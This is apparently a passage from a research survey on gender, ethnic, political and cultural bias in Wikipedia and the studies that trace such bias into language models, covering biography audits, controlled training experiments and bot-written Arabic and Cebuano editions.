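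Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, looked at which section of a biography mentions an event. The actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers eloped in 1930. Young's article described the marriage under "Career", while Withers's described it under "Personal Life".

To find out how common this was, Sun and Peng collected the articles of 10,412 celebrities in eight occupations and used a program to pick out words for events, such as "wedding" or "award". For each event they calculated an odds ratio:

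odds ratio = (men's mentions of the event / men's mentions of all other events) ÷ (women's mentions of the event / women's mentions of all other events)

If weddings made up 10 of 1,000 events in men's career sections and 40 of 1,000 in women's, the odds ratio would be 0.24. A low ratio marks an event as typical of women. To check the program for bias, Sun and Peng put 50 female and 50 male names into the same sentences. The program recognised most events equally well for both.

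In the career sections of writers, actors, comedians, podcasters and dancers, words for marriage or divorce were among the five events most typical of women. They were not in the men's top five for any occupation. For women artists, the top five instead included "paint" and "exhibit", and for women chefs, "hire" and "debut". These lists show which events differ most between the sexes, not how much of the text those events take up. Some groups were also small, and only 39 women musicians had a career section.

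Describing a woman's wedding in the career section of her article could affect models that learn from an article's structure. Wikiformer, for example, trains on queries built from section headings, so it could learn to match a query about a woman's career with a passage about her marriage. Sun and Peng did not train such a model.

### Matching each biography with a similar one

More men than women play professional baseball, so comparing word counts in men's and women's articles partly compares athletes with everyone else. The prominence of "baseball" in men's articles therefore doesn't show that editors leave out women's baseball careers, and the other word counts call for the same caution. In *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, Field, Park and colleagues (2021) tried to remove such differences by pairing each woman's biography with that of the most similar man.

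The study started with 444,045 biographies of living people from March 2020, leaving out very short articles. It measured how similar two people were by the categories that editors put at the foot of each article, such as "American short story writers". Rarer shared categories counted for more, so two American short story writers made a better match than two people who shared only "Living people".

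Articles with many categories share more of them with everyone, which would make them match too often. Dividing by the number of categories goes too far the other way and favours articles with few. Field and colleagues used a compromise, dividing the weights by

0.7 × 9.3 + 0.3 × n

where n is the article's number of categories and 9.3 is the average. An article with 30 categories is then divided by 15.5 and one with 10 by 9.5, so the longer list is penalised 1.6 times as much instead of three times. Field and colleagues dropped any pair with fewer than two categories in common, which left 64,828 of the 108,915 women.

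After matching, general sports words such as "season", "league" and "club" were no longer among the words most typical of articles about men, and words such as "wife" and "himself" replaced them. Matching also changed some conclusions about article length.

| Group | Average words, group | Average words, all comparison articles | Average words, group after matching | Average words, matched articles |
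|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 902 | 711 | 943 | 959 |
| Asian Americans | 738 | 711 | 792 | 854 |
| Hispanic and Latino Americans | 973 | 711 | 1,017 | 1,027 |

Without matching, African Americans, Hispanic and Latino Americans, and Asian Americans all seemed to have longer articles than other Americans. With matching, the difference disappeared for the first two groups, and Asian Americans had shorter articles than the comparison group. The unmatched comparison group had included many people in occupations that tend to get short articles, which hid the shortfall.

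Articles about women were also shorter than those about matched men, at 669 words compared with 792. Earlier studies, including one by Wagner and colleagues, had found the opposite. Field and colleagues suggest that, besides matching, the difference in findings may be due to their excluding the shortest articles and people who had died, or to changes in Wikipedia. The articles about women were about 18 months newer on average and had fewer edits, so some of the gap may close as editors add to them.

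The researchers also found that articles about transgender women gave 7.3% of their length to personal life, compared with 1.9% for matched men. For non-binary people and their matches, the figures were 8.5% and 2.7%. The two comparisons used only 134 and 127 pairs, respectively. The personal-life sections often discussed the person's gender identity, which the person's own public statements may have made prominent.

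The method depends on editors having assigned categories fairly, and it gives no results for the 40% of women for whom it found no good match. These may include women whose careers are least like men's. Field and colleagues also caution that a remaining difference could come from society or published sources as easily as from editors.

Matching is the right way to test whether editors describe similar people differently. The unmatched text also matters for the effect on a language model, because the model trains on all the biographies, including those of the footballers. It can learn to associate men with sport whether or not any editor was unfair.

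### Links between biographies

*Women Through the Glass Ceiling* also measured the links among biographies in the English Wikipedia. Among people born since 1900, women were the subjects of 16.8% of biographies and received 10.5% of the links from articles about men and 45.1% of the links from articles about women. For people born earlier, the corresponding figures were 7.8%, 6.9% and 30.5%. Only the tendency of articles about women to link to other women was significant by the paper's test. Some of that tendency must come from occupation, since articles about actresses link to other actresses and articles about footballers link to other footballers.

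The totals suggest that women's biographies receive roughly their proportional share of links, or more. For people born before 1900, the team shuffled the network, changing where links came from but keeping the number of links into each article. In the shuffled network 9.8% of links led to women, so the true share must have been about the same, which is more than women's share of the biographies. For people born later, about 16% of all links would have led to women, almost exactly their share of the biographies, if women's articles had as many outgoing links as men's.

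Women were under-represented among the most prominent biographies. The team ranked biographies with PageRank, a formula that scores a page by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from high-scoring pages. Among people born since 1900, women made up less than 16.8% of the top-ranked biographies at every cutoff the team used. Among people born earlier, women were under-represented only in about the top thousand.

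So if a developer samples links uniformly to make training pairs, the average woman's biography may appear about as often as the average man's. The gap between them would be much smaller than in the invented example above, where women had 20% of the biographies and 10% of the links. But biographies of a few very prominent men would appear in a large share of the pairs, and women's biographies would be paired with other women's unusually often. These link counts are from 2014, when the English Wikipedia had fewer than half as many biographies as it has now.

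### Political slant

Political slant is harder to measure because researchers first have to decide what counts as evidence of it. In *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2012) used phrases favoured by Democrats or Republicans in Congress to estimate the slant of about 28,000 articles on American politics. They found that Wikipedia's early articles leaned towards the Democrats on average, and that the average moved closer to neutral over the encyclopedia's first decade. Most articles changed little, and the shift came mainly from new articles that leaned the other way.

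An encyclopedia can therefore be balanced as a whole while many of its articles are slanted. This could matter because a model's knowledge of a subject may depend heavily on one article. If that article is slanted, a slant towards the other party in an article on another subject would not correct it.

Counting phrases can also make ordinary language look like slant. Suppose one party says "death tax" and the other says "estate tax", which is the legal name. An article that used the legal name would count as leaning towards the second party, and so might one that quoted that party's politicians to criticise them.

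*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado 2024), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, measured the sentiment attached to about 1,600 politically charged terms in Wikipedia, mostly the names of public figures. Rozado had an OpenAI model classify the use of each term in Wikipedia paragraphs as positive, negative or neutral. Names on the right tended to appear with more negative sentiment than names on the left, a difference he calls mild to moderate. He found it for American presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress and journalists, among others, but not for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

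Rozado then examined OpenAI's embeddings, which are a model's representations of words and passages. He found a similar pattern, in which names associated with the left tended to be closer to positive words. He suggested that Wikipedia's slant may be reaching AI systems.

Sentiment is a doubtful measure of bias, because a fair account of a politician's conviction for fraud will be negative. Rozado's results would show unfairness only if the people he compared had behaved equally well, or at least had received equally favorable coverage in reliable sources. He also used a language model to rate the sentiment of Wikipedia's paragraphs. If OpenAI's models share a tendency to associate the right with negative words, that tendency could have affected both the ratings and the embeddings, making Wikipedia's text and the embeddings look more alike than they are.

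Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) give advice on studying neutrality in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*. Most of them work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, so they have an interest in the results of such studies. They argue that neutrality on Wikipedia has two parts, tone and due weight. A researcher can judge tone from an article, but judging due weight, the policy's rule of proportion, requires examining the sources. A biased source can still be reliable, as a government website is for the government's position.

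They therefore recommend that researchers choose a baseline carefully, explain its weaknesses, and separate bias in the sources that editors cite from bias in the sources available to them. They also warn against judging single edits or editors in isolation, because people with opposing views may produce a balanced article together. The period also matters, because editors were still developing many of Wikipedia's rules in its early years.

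This advice suits someone who wants to know whether editors follow their own policy. A developer may need a different standard, because an article that follows the policy can still pass on a slant in its sources.

### From the text to a model

Of these studies, Rozado's comparison with OpenAI's embeddings comes closest to connecting Wikipedia's text with a model's behaviour, but the similarity doesn't show that one caused the other. Newspapers write about the same politicians, and Wikipedia's editors rely on newspapers, so a model trained on news reports and never on Wikipedia could show the same pattern. Without access to OpenAI's training mixture, outsiders cannot check how much of either source it contains.

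The other audit findings also cannot show whether a model learned a skew from Wikipedia. To find that out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the articles, or with the suspect passages rewritten. Audits can identify which passages to rewrite.

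## Controlled training experiments

Researchers have trained the same model on different corpora, tracked one model as it learned, and retrained models on altered text. Most such experiments use English text and small models of older designs. Nearly all measure associations between gender and other words, so they reveal more about framing bias than about coverage bias.

### Measuring bias with probabilities

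Steed and colleagues measured RoBERTa's upstream bias with a common score based on the probabilities of "she" and "he" in a sentence about an occupation. For an occupation y, the score is

log [ p(she | y) / π(she) ] − log [ p(he | y) / π(he) ]

where p is a pronoun's probability when the occupation is visible and π is its probability when the occupation is hidden. A positive score means that the occupation is associated with women, a negative one that it is associated with men.

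Suppose that with the occupation hidden, a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 20%. With "nurse" visible, the figures are 50% and 40%, so the score is log 2 − log 0.83, or 0.88. With "surgeon" visible, they are 75% and 10%, and the score is −0.92. "He" is still the more likely pronoun for a nurse, but "nurse" gets a positive score because it doubled the probability of "she".

This correction matters for Wikipedia because about four in five of its English biographies are about men, so a model trained on them may favour "he" whatever the occupation. The score subtracts that general preference and keeps only the differences between occupations. Researchers disagree about whether to subtract it. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of a Dutch model in which the researchers accepted links between pronouns and professions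 but counted the general preference for male pronouns as bias.

Delobelle and colleagues also found that different measures of bias often give conflicting results. Some measures put a word into a supposedly neutral sentence and examine the model's representation of it. Scores from the sentence "There is the ..." had a slightly negative correlation with scores from "The ... is there", which uses the same words in a different order. The researchers recommend using scores that don't rely on representations, such as the probability score above, and also testing the model in an actual application.

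### Wikipedia compared with web text

Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*. They trained twelve BERT models, one for each combination of four sizes (from 11 million to 110 million parameters) and three datasets (English Wikipedia, a collection of web pages called CC-100, and both together). Each model trained for 8,000 steps, adjusting its parameters once per step after processing a batch of text. Within each dataset, all four sizes received the same text. For the combined dataset, the team alternated between the two corpora at every step, which gave Wikipedia far more weight than its size alone would have.

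The probability score was calculated for 28 occupations and its sign ignored, so a high value meant a strong association with either gender. The scores rose slightly with model size in the models trained on Wikipedia, fell in those trained on web pages, and showed no consistent trend in those trained on both.

The rise on Wikipedia is weak evidence, because the team trained only one model for each combination of size and corpus, and two training runs on the same text can differ by chance. In an earlier study, *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), Webster, Wang and colleagues tested versions of BERT that Google had released, with 29 million to 334 million parameters, and found that gender associations did not change systematically with size. However, they used different measures.

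The models trained on Wikipedia did better on Ali and colleagues' other upstream measure. The researchers gave each model unfinished sentences about some 50 identity groups, such as "Muslim people are", took the 20 most likely next words, and used a separate program to rate how negative those words were. The models trained on Wikipedia gave the least negative completions, those trained on web pages gave the most negative, and those trained on both fell in between. Larger models tended to give more negative completions regardless of the corpus.

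The models also differed in the kind of negative words they produced. Those trained on web pages often produced "stupid", "sick" or "insane", while those trained on Wikipedia produced "wrong", "injured" or "wounded". The rating program counts all of these as negative, even though "stupid" is an insult and "injured" describes a misfortune, so the average ratings may understate how much more hostile the web models' output was. Which corpus is more biased therefore depends on the kind of bias. A developer who replaced Wikipedia with web pages might get slightly weaker gender stereotypes but worse abuse of religious minorities or disabled people.

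Ali and colleagues also looked for causes in the text. They counted how often each occupation occurred with male and with female pronouns, and compared the two corpora using a standardised log odds ratio. A negative value means the pairing is more typical of Wikipedia, and a positive value means it is more typical of the web pages. They treated values beyond 1.645 in either direction as significant.

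| Occupation | With "he", "him", "his" or "himself" | With "she", "her", "hers" or "herself" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −3.37 | 2.47 |
| Professor | −4.14 | 1.33 |

"Teacher" therefore goes with male pronouns more in Wikipedia than on the web, and with female pronouns more on the web. For "professor", only the difference in male pronouns is significant. These values measure differences between the corpora, not the share of teachers that either corpus calls "he". Male pronouns were more typical of Wikipedia for all ten occupations in the published list, but the difference was significant only for these two.

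The two corpora may describe different kinds of teachers. A Wikipedia biography might mention that a politician once worked as a teacher, while a parent's blog might describe the woman who teaches the local first grade. Ali and colleagues suggest that the shortage of women's biographies could explain the stereotypes in the Wikipedia models. However, a shortage that affected every occupation equally would mostly cancel out in the probability score. The stereotypes more likely come from differences between occupations, such as how each corpus uses pronouns with "teacher" and with "nurse".

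The models in this experiment were also undertrained. Google trained the released BERT for a million steps, 125 times as many as these models, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were less capable as a result. They also warn against applying their findings to other model families.

### How gender associations develop during training

van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, followed a model through its training on Wikipedia. They used an LSTM, a kind of network that was common before the transformer, the design behind BERT and today's chatbots. They trained it three times from different random starting points, on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. Each run made 40 passes over the text, and they saved copies of the model along the way.

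Using only the list of numbers that represents each word, a simple classifier could tell male words from female ones, such as "son" from "daughter", about 85% of the time after one pass over the text and 93% after three. By then, a single position in the list, which the paper calls the gender unit, held most of the information about gender. A classifier that used only this number did no better than chance early in training but was right about 90% of the time after four passes.

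They divide the process into three phases. In the formation phase, roughly the first third of the first pass, the best indicator of gender shifted from one position to another. In the consolidation phase, which lasted until about the third pass, the model settled on one position and gradually rearranged its words around it. The signal then grew stronger in the specialisation phase.

The model's gender unit mainly separated female words from all other words, while information about male words was spread across the other units. van der Wal and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models treat male as the default and predict a female word only when the text gives a specific reason to. Wikipedia's many biographies of men might encourage such a default, but so might other English text, and the team had no model trained on another corpus for comparison.

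The model's gender associations with occupations grew fastest in the first half of the first pass through the text. It associated "nurse" with women sooner than "receptionist", probably because "nurse" appeared 783 times in the text and "receptionist" only 66. Early on, how often an occupation appeared best predicted its association. Later, the associations correlated with the proportions of men and women in American jobs, at about 0.4. The model had no access to employment statistics, so it must have learned this pattern from the articles.

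To measure bias in whole sentences, the team checked whether the model encoded "A janitor is playing the guitar" more like the same sentence about a man or the same sentence about a woman. At the end of training, an occupation's association in the word lists correlated moderately with its bias in sentences (0.6).

To test whether one caused the other, they found the pattern of numbers that best separated male from female words and deleted it from every word's list. Three rounds of this reduced the average bias in sentences to just above 0.01, and the model still predicted words almost as well as before. This worked much less well on a copy of the model saved after one pass, when gender information was still scattered.

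In the word lists, the first round of deletion weakened the associations of occupations with women but strengthened those with men. In whole sentences, it mostly weakened the associations with men, and van der Wal and colleagues could not explain why. Removing only the most obvious gender signal might therefore worsen a model's treatment of one gender, and a developer would have to check each gender separately to notice.

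### Removing articles

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) investigates which articles a bias comes from. The researchers trained GloVe on a 29,344-article version of Simple English Wikipedia, a separate edition in basic English. GloVe is an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, based on which words appear near it.

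They measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares a set of science words with a set of arts words. For each word c, it calculates

g(c) = (average similarity of c to male words) − (average similarity of c to female words)

and the score for the whole set of embeddings is

B = [ average g of science words − average g of arts words ] / standard deviation of g

where the standard deviation covers both sets. If science words were on average 0.04 closer to male words, arts words 0.04 closer to female words, and the standard deviation was 0.08, the score would be 1. On Simple English Wikipedia it was 0.96.

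An article's contribution is B with the article in the corpus minus B without it. Measuring this directly would mean retraining nearly 30,000 times, which would take too long, so the team estimated each contribution. GloVe learns from a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together. Removing an article subtracts its pairs from the table, and the team approximated how much this would shift the embeddings of the words in the test. They then removed the articles with the largest estimated effects and trained new embeddings on the rest.

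| Articles removed | Change in score after removing those that most increased it | Change in score after removing those that most reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40% | +32% |
| 30 | −57% | +53% |
| 100 | −147% | +79% |
| 300 | −187% | +84% |

A fall of more than 100% means the association reversed, so science words became closer to female words. Removing 100 articles, about one in 300, was enough to cause this reversal. Removing articles at random rarely made a significant difference. The estimates were also accurate, with a correlation of over 0.99 between the predicted and actual changes. The results for ten articles are less certain than the others. The team removed four sets of that size across this test and one unrelated to gender, and two of the four had no significant effect.

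This is direct evidence that a few Wikipedia articles can cause a measured bias, but part of the effect comes from the test itself, which gives rare words the same weight as common ones even though a few articles can greatly change a rare word's embedding. Brunet and colleagues found that removing documents shifted the embeddings of rare words most. In a second corpus, of *New York Times* articles, many of the most influential documents were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were among the rarest words in the test.

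The newspaper articles also produced a gender association, with a score of 1.14, so the problem is not unique to Wikipedia. The two scores are hard to compare because the team used different training settings for each corpus. Simple English Wikipedia had only 17 million tokens in this experiment. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, ten articles would have much less effect on common words, though they might still matter for a person or place that few other documents mention.

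### Swapping gendered words

Developers can also keep every article and add altered sentences. In counterfactual data augmentation, a program copies sentences that contain gendered words and reverses the genders in the copies, so that "the man who pioneered the church" also appears as "the woman who pioneered the church". Webster and colleagues did this with English Wikipedia and trained a large BERT from scratch on the original and altered sentences.

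They compared it with Google's released BERT on three tasks after further training. The first task was to identify whom a pronoun referred to. The second was to rate how similar a sentence about a man or a woman was to the same sentence about someone in a given occupation, such as a nurse. For both tasks, bias is measured as the correlation between the model's gender associations and women's share of each occupation in American employment statistics, so zero is ideal. The third task was to identify people's occupations from online biographies. Its bias score is higher when the gap between the model's success on men's and women's biographies depends more on which gender dominates the occupation.

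| Task | Bias, released BERT | Bias, with swapped sentences | Task performance, released BERT | Task performance, with swapped sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun reference | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Occupations from biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Bias almost disappeared in sentence similarity, although results varied a lot between repeated runs of the further training (standard deviation 0.21). Bias fell by a third in pronoun reference and did not fall in recognising occupations. Performance hardly changed. The pattern was the same for a large ALBERT, with bias falling from 0.50 to 0.12 in pronoun reference and from 0.64 to 0.20 in sentence similarity.

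The altered words matter because the team set out to change the wording, but they used a released model as the baseline instead of training one on the unaltered text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a more recent experiment with small models, has a better control. It reports that adding gender-swapped sentences made the corpus 59% larger and stopped the steady growth of bias during training. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicates reduced bias only slightly. The model trained with the swapped sentences was slower to learn some grammar at first, but it nearly caught up with longer training.

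When Webster and colleagues swapped only first names beginning with A to M, choosing each new name's gender at random, the model's gender associations also weakened for names beginning with N to Z. The model had apparently learned something about gender in general, not just about the names in the swapped sentences.

How much bias a model learns depends on more than its training text. Webster and colleagues also tried increasing dropout, the random switching off of parts of a network during training. With ordinary Wikipedia text and more dropout, BERT's bias in pronoun reference fell from 0.37 to 0.10, a larger reduction than swapping achieved, though performance dropped from 0.93 to 0.88. The released base and large versions of ALBERT performed equally well at this task, but their bias scores were 0.28 and 0.50, a difference that an audit of the articles could not have predicted.

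None of these tests measured how swapping affects factual knowledge, which is one of the main reasons to train on Wikipedia. A swapped sentence about a real person is usually false. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), an early paper on the method, avoids nonsense such as "King Elizabeth" by not swapping gendered words that refer to someone named in the text. But nearly every "he" or "she" in a biography refers to a named person, so this rule would leave most of the framing bias in biographies untouched. Without the rule, the model would be trained on false statements, such as that Ada Lovelace was Byron's son.

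### Rewriting text in gender-neutral language

Another approach replaces gendered words with neutral ones instead of their opposites. In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI* (2024), Bartl and Leavy used a program to change "he" and "she" to "they", and 91 gendered nouns to neutral ones, such as "fireman" to "firefighter". They trained one set of word embeddings on the original text and another on the rewritten text. Only 20% of their 250 million tokens came from Wikipedia, and the rest came from news and other web pages, so the results apply to Wikipedia only indirectly.

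They ran five versions of the association test that Brunet and colleagues had used, and concluded that rewriting reduced stereotyping on all five. For example, the score linking men's names with careers and women's with family fell from 1.28 to 1.06, and the one linking each gender with its stereotypical professions fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Scores on two tests of how well the embeddings captured similarity in meaning fell by at most 0.01.

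These results are weaker than they look. Bartl and Leavy also report each score as an effect size, which fell clearly on only one of the five tests, from 1.87 to 1.18 for computer science and childcare. It barely changed on two tests and rose on two, from 1.37 to 1.51 for mathematics and arts and from 0.86 to 1.04 for science and arts. Rewriting seems to have made the differences between words smaller overall without always making them less consistent.

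Gender also remained easy to detect after the pronouns were rewritten. A classifier sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations into male and female with 96% accuracy, down from 98%. Without "he" and "she", the model presumably relied on names, remaining gendered words such as "mother", and the subjects that tend to appear with them. Rewriting pronouns also doesn't change how an article presents someone's life, such as by putting a woman's wedding under "Career".

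### Whether bias in the pretrained model reaches its uses

Researchers disagree about how much bias from pretraining matters after fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues traced most downstream bias to the fine-tuning data, while Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, traced it mostly to the pretrained model.

Steed and colleagues have strong evidence that fine-tuning data can produce bias without pretraining in one of their two tasks, recognising occupations from biographies. Besides reducing the gender associations in RoBERTa, they fine-tuned versions with no pretraining. These were less accurate than the pretrained model (80.4% compared with 86.3%), but their bias followed almost the same pattern across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. These versions had never processed Wikipedia, so they must have learned this bias from the biographies used for fine-tuning.

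Their other task was detecting abuse in about 130,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The bias was a tendency to flag harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, such as gay people. Pretraining mattered more in this task. When the team deleted every mention of the groups from the fine-tuning data, a model without pretraining lost its original pattern of bias, but the pretrained model's pattern still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original. The pretrained model also still classified the single word "gay" as abusive. A model can rely on what it learned in pretraining if the fine-tuning data contain nothing about a group.

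Jentzsch and Turan fine-tuned seven pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. They made a male and a female version of each test review by changing its gendered words, and defined bias as

bias = average of (rating of male version − rating of female version)

on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Of 63 classifiers, 57 had a statistically significant bias, and 41 of those favoured the male versions. The biases were tiny. Even in the worst case, changing the gendered words shifted the rating by an average of less than 0.02.

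Jentzsch and Turan also fine-tuned the models on reviews without gendered words, and on reviews that appeared in both a male and a female version. In most cases, neither change affected the size of the bias much. For the base version of BERT, with the longest list of gendered words, the average shift was 0.0056 with the original reviews, 0.0060 without gendered words and 0.0055 with both versions. ALBERT's biases were about twice as large as BERT's, and larger models of each type were usually more biased than smaller ones. They concluded that the bias came from pretraining.

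Some of their own figures are evidence against this. The base version of RoBERTa favoured the male versions by 0.0020 when fine-tuned on the original reviews, but favoured neither when fine-tuned on balanced ones. All the classifiers they name as having no significant bias had also been fine-tuned on balanced reviews. Because the seven models had learned from similar text, mostly Wikipedia and books, the differences between them are more likely to come from their size and design than from anything in Wikipedia's articles.

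The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they trained the models on different tasks. In the biographies, gender is related to the correct answer, since most surgeons are men and most nurses are women. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model a gender association even if it starts with none. Whether a film review is positive has little to do with whether it contains "he" or "she", so fine-tuning on reviews is less likely to change the associations a model already has. The studies also measured bias differently. Steed and colleagues compared error rates on texts about different people, while Jentzsch and Turan compared results on the same text with only the gender changed.

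Webster and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their changes to the Wikipedia text reduced bias in pronoun reference and sentence similarity, even after further training. The changes did not reduce bias in recognising occupations from biographies, the task in which Steed and colleagues found that pretraining made almost no difference.

Of these studies, only Ali and colleagues compared pretraining on Wikipedia with pretraining on web pages and then measured downstream bias. They fine-tuned all twelve models to detect abusive comments. Larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments regardless of corpus, and every model did worst on terms such as "gay", "queer" and "homosexual". For this use, the choice between Wikipedia and web text seems to have mattered less than model size and the fine-tuning examples.

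People now often give a language model written instructions instead of fine-tuning it for each task, so the model gets no labelled examples that could replace the associations it learned in pretraining. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* found that gender bias in pretrained models that predict the next word, such as Mistral and Falcon, carried over when they were prompted. Findings from fine-tuned BERT models may therefore understate how much pretraining text matters for a chatbot. However, the study compared finished models and did not vary the amount of Wikipedia in their training.

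No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared bias in current next-word models trained on Wikipedia with bias in those trained on web text. Such an experiment would not need very large models, and it could reuse the ones that Gottesman and colleagues trained on the English Wikipedia. Researchers would need to train matching models several times each on the same amount of web text and give both sets the same tests.

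## Other language editions and machine-written text

The English Wikipedia is a tiny part of a large model's training data because there is so much other English text online. Most languages have far less. If a developer can find only 50 million tokens in a language, and 10 million of them come from Wikipedia, that edition supplies 20% of the text, about ninety times the English edition's share in the first phase of Soofi S's training. The edition's flaws then have correspondingly more influence on the model.

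An edition also doesn't necessarily reflect the people who speak its language. In *Gender Bias and Under-Representation in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages*, Chen, Mahoney and colleagues (2021) compared the size of nine editions with the number of native speakers. In June 2020 there were 29 articles for every 1,000 speakers of French, 17 for English, 3.4 for Arabic, 1.2 for Chinese and 0.26 for Wolof, a West African language. The Chinese government blocks Wikipedia, so articles in Chinese are more likely to come from the roughly 40 million speakers in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere than from the mainland. In other editions, many articles come from people who don't speak the language, or from programs.

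### Articles written by bots

Machine-written articles are much older than chatbots. In 2002, Wikipedia's first bot, a program that edits through its own account, turned American census results into articles, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025). Programs have since generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions.

Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish editor Sverker Johansson, generated most of the articles in the Cebuano and Waray editions, which are in two languages of the Philippines. These articles are mostly short entries on species and places, filled in from databases, so the Cebuano edition takes up little space for its number of pages.

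Such an edition has an unusual coverage bias, because a beetle or a stream gets an article if it has a row in a database, whether or not any Cebuano speaker wants to read about it. A model trained on the text would learn a few sentence patterns well and many names, but not much about how people use the language.

### A million articles in Egyptian Arabic

Wikipedia has an edition in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and others in spoken varieties, including Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. *Learning From Arabic Corpora But Not Always From Arabic Speakers* (Alshahrani, Wali and Matthews, 2022) examined how these three editions had grown. The Egyptian edition grew from about 20,000 articles in mid-2019 to almost 1.6 million three years later. It then had more articles than the standard Arabic edition, but only 190 active users. In June 2020 alone it gained about 253,000 articles,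 more than ten times as many as the English Wikipedia gained that month.

One registered user had created over a million of the Egyptian edition's articles, or 63% of the total. A book by one of the edition's most active contributors describes the method, which puts facts from Wikidata and the English Wikipedia into templates, ready-made sentences with gaps for details such as a person's name and country. Nobody revised the results. The edition also had few pages where editors talk to one another. Discussion pages, user pages and other non-articles made up only 20% of its pages, compared with 79% to 85% in the English, standard Arabic and Moroccan editions.

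These articles are hard for developers to filter out because they came from an ordinary user's account and Wikipedia's records don't mark them as automatic. The records list only 15 of the Egyptian edition's 1.6 million articles as the work of bots, compared with 40% of articles in the standard Arabic edition.

### Models trained on three Arabic editions

In *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2023) tested whether the origin of the text matters by training models on each of the three editions as they stood in January 2023.

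Their first test used word embeddings. If these have captured what a capital city is, then

Rabat − Cairo + Egypt

should give a list of numbers close to the one for Morocco. The test had 1,520 such analogies about the capitals, currencies, nationalities and continents of 20 Arab states. For the second test, the team trained small versions of RoBERTa from scratch and had them fill in the hidden word in 160 sentences, such as "Cairo is the capital of" followed by a gap. A model succeeded if the right word was among its ten most likely answers, or among its hundred most likely by a looser standard.

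| Edition | Articles | Words | Analogies, first answer right | Analogies, right answer in top 10 | Hidden words, top 10 | Hidden words, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 1,197,467 | 258.7 million | 53.9% | 79.7% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Egyptian | 1,616,530 | 65.6 million | 13.9% | 33.1% | 8.1% | 35.0% |
| Moroccan | 6,426 | 0.7 million | 1.9% | 8.2% | 0% | 0.6% |

The analogy scores are from the embedding method, of the five tested, that worked best for the Egyptian edition. The standard edition scored highest with all five. Alshahrani and colleagues conclude that a corpus has to be both large and "organic", meaning written by people who speak the language. The Moroccan edition was written mostly by people but is far too small, and the Egyptian edition has the most articles but was largely generated from templates.

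The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The average Egyptian article has 41 words and the average standard Arabic one 216, so the Egyptian corpus is a quarter of the size. The models trained on it might have done badly just because they had less text. The team did not retrain on a standard Arabic corpus cut to 65.6 million words, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

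The team made a cleaner comparison within the standard edition by removing its 480,000 bot-written articles. Analogy scores hardly changed. On the hidden-word test, the top-ten score rose from 43.1% to 45.6%, a difference of four sentences out of 160, and the top-fifty score rose from 45.0% to 51.3%. The team takes this as evidence that automatic articles can do harm. But those articles averaged about 17 words each and made up 40% of the edition's articles but only 3% of its words, so a large effect would have been surprising. It is safer to conclude that they added almost nothing. Neither test examined culture or opinion, so the claim that such corpora produce models lacking "cultural richness" is still inferred from the text alone.

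### Measuring how Western a corpus is

Text that people wrote in Arabic can still be mostly about places outside the Arab world. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected Arabic Twitter posts that made sense only with an Arab name, dish or place, and removed that word. They then tested whether a model preferred to fill the gap with Arab or Western entities, drawn from lists of more than 20,000.

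Their Cultural Bias Score compares every Arab entity with every Western one. For a sentence t with a gap, N Arab entities a and M Western entities b,

score = (number of pairs in which P(b | t) > P(a | t)) / (N × M)

and the result is averaged over all the sentences. Since each sentence refers to Arab culture, a good model should score close to 0%.

Suppose a model is completing a sentence about an Arab home-cooked lunch. It gives the Arab dishes makloube and kabsa probabilities of 3% and 0.5%, and the Western dishes lasagne and pizza 2% and 1%. The Western dish is more probable in two of the four Arab-Western pairs, both involving kabsa, so the score is 50%. It would still be 50% if makloube's probability rose to 30%, because the score depends only on which dish in each pair is more probable, not on the size of the difference. A model could therefore nearly always suggest a suitable dish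 and still get a high score if it rated the less common Arab dishes below lasagne.

Existing models mostly scored between 40% and 60%, including some trained only on Arabic. To see whether the training text might be responsible, Naous and colleagues applied the score to six Arabic corpora: Wikipedia, web pages, tweets, one collection of international news and two of local news. They trained a 4-gram model on each. Such a model predicts a word from the three words before it, purely by counting:

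P(word | three words before) = count of all four words together / count of the first three

Wikipedia was the most Western-centred of the six sources, followed by international news and web pages. Local news and tweets had the lowest scores. Naous and colleagues attribute Wikipedia's result to its many articles on Western subjects, and suggest that machine translation from English may account for some of the Western content on the web.

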